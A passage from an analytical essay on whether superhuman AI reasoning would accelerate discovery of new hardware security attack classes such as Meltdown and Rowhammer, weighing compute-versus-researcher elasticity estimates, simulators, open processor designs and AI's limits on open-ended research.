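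The closest estimates concern AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI without more computing power for experiments. It uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined researchers and computing power between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A simple model of these changes gives an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58, which suggests researchers can easily replace computing power.

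But AI models also became much larger during those years. If researchers need to experiment on models nearly as large as the best ones, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra reasoning is useless without extra experiments.

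Both estimates are fragile, resting on 27 yearly observations of four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could make the lower estimate badly wrong. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line between substitutes and complements. They still describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

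Other forecasts assume a value for the elasticity of substitution. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the different tasks in AI research as complements, with an elasticity below 1, and does not model shortages of computing power for experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines mental and physical inputs with an elasticity of 1 and gives mental work a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for around 70 per cent of American research spending. With those values, a thousandfold increase in mental work raises research effort about 126-fold.

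There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to attack discovery. An experiment close to the size of the best AI models takes a large share of a company's computing power, while a test for Meltdown costs almost nothing. If reasoning became abundant, the number of processor experiments would increase, because AI agents could write the test programs and rent more machines. Tests on memory chips would increase more slowly, because somebody has to obtain the modules and connect them to special boards.

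The model also represents discovery as a steady flow, but a new attack class is a single event that may depend on very few experiments. The Graz team, for example, could have tested for Meltdown long before they did. In such cases experiments are already plentiful, and the elasticity matters less than whether anyone chooses the right test. A low elasticity is more plausible for discoveries like ColumnDisturb, which required many measurements to rule out other causes.

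### What can replace an experiment?

A reasoner with access only to documents could use other people's experiments, as Prescher used Fogh's. An AI system that had read every paper, bug report and forum post could search them for unexplained observations on a scale no person could match. But researchers seldom publish failed experiments, and companies sometimes publish incorrect information, such as AMD's assurance about its Zen 5 processors.

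Patents sometimes reveal details that manuals leave out, as Intel's did for the three-table prefetcher. But they don't show whether the company ever built the invention, and they come out late, as Intel's Rowhammer application did.

Open processor designs are a much better substitute. Anyone can read the complete logic of an open processor, simulate it exactly, and sometimes prove that a particular leak can't occur, as Sprengers and colleagues did for their prefetcher defence. Finding a leak like Spectre in such a chip becomes a problem of reasoning and computation, as in cryptography. But an open design doesn't show what Intel or Apple has built, so although it can suggest which kinds of leak to look for, somebody still has to test each commercial chip.

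Simulators contain only what somebody has put into them. An exact simulation of Intel's circuits would have shown Meltdown, because the flaw was in the logic, but outsiders would have had to guess that part of the design. A logic simulator could not have shown Rowhammer, because its memory cells keep their values by definition. A simulation of the physics could have shown it in principle, but earlier work on read disturbance found that such simulations gave wrong answers until researchers adjusted them to match real chips.

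These substitutes therefore work well for documented logic but badly for physical effects that nobody has measured. A manufacturer's AI system would have a large advantage over everyone else's, because it could read the designs, simulate them and search years of internal test results.

### Would better reasoning also mean choosing better questions?

AI has improved fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. They have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by leading agents.

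Discovering an attack class involves both kinds of task. Checking the result is often easy, because the program either reads the secret or doesn't. Deciding what to test and noticing that an odd result is important are open-ended. Mythos Preview used a check for memory errors to find thousands of bugs, while the HTTP Terminator needed Kettle to decide which surprises to pursue. If the gap persists, AI could become superhuman at searching known classes and remain mediocre at finding new ones.

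The rejected papers are only modest evidence for this, because they tested AI research and used current models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Shared-parser confusion suggests that a model can propose a general principle when an experiment gives it a good clue. Questions about attacks are also less open-ended than most research questions, because any leak that breaks a clear security rule counts as a success.

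*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) identifies a harder problem, which is inventing a new measurement when the existing ones are inadequate. Automated laboratories can choose their own experiments, but people have usually decided in advance which actions and measurements are possible. Adam, a robot scientist, could choose only among experiments on how microbes grow. A more capable system would have to invent measurements itself, and relatively few researchers have worked on this.

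On ordinary computers, inventing a measurement often means only writing a new program. Flush+Reload, for example, needed only instructions that processors already had. A superhuman reasoner could probably invent many more such measurements and try them the same day. It could not use software to detect a signal that no part of the computer records, such as radio waves from a cable, unless it found a component that happened to respond to it.
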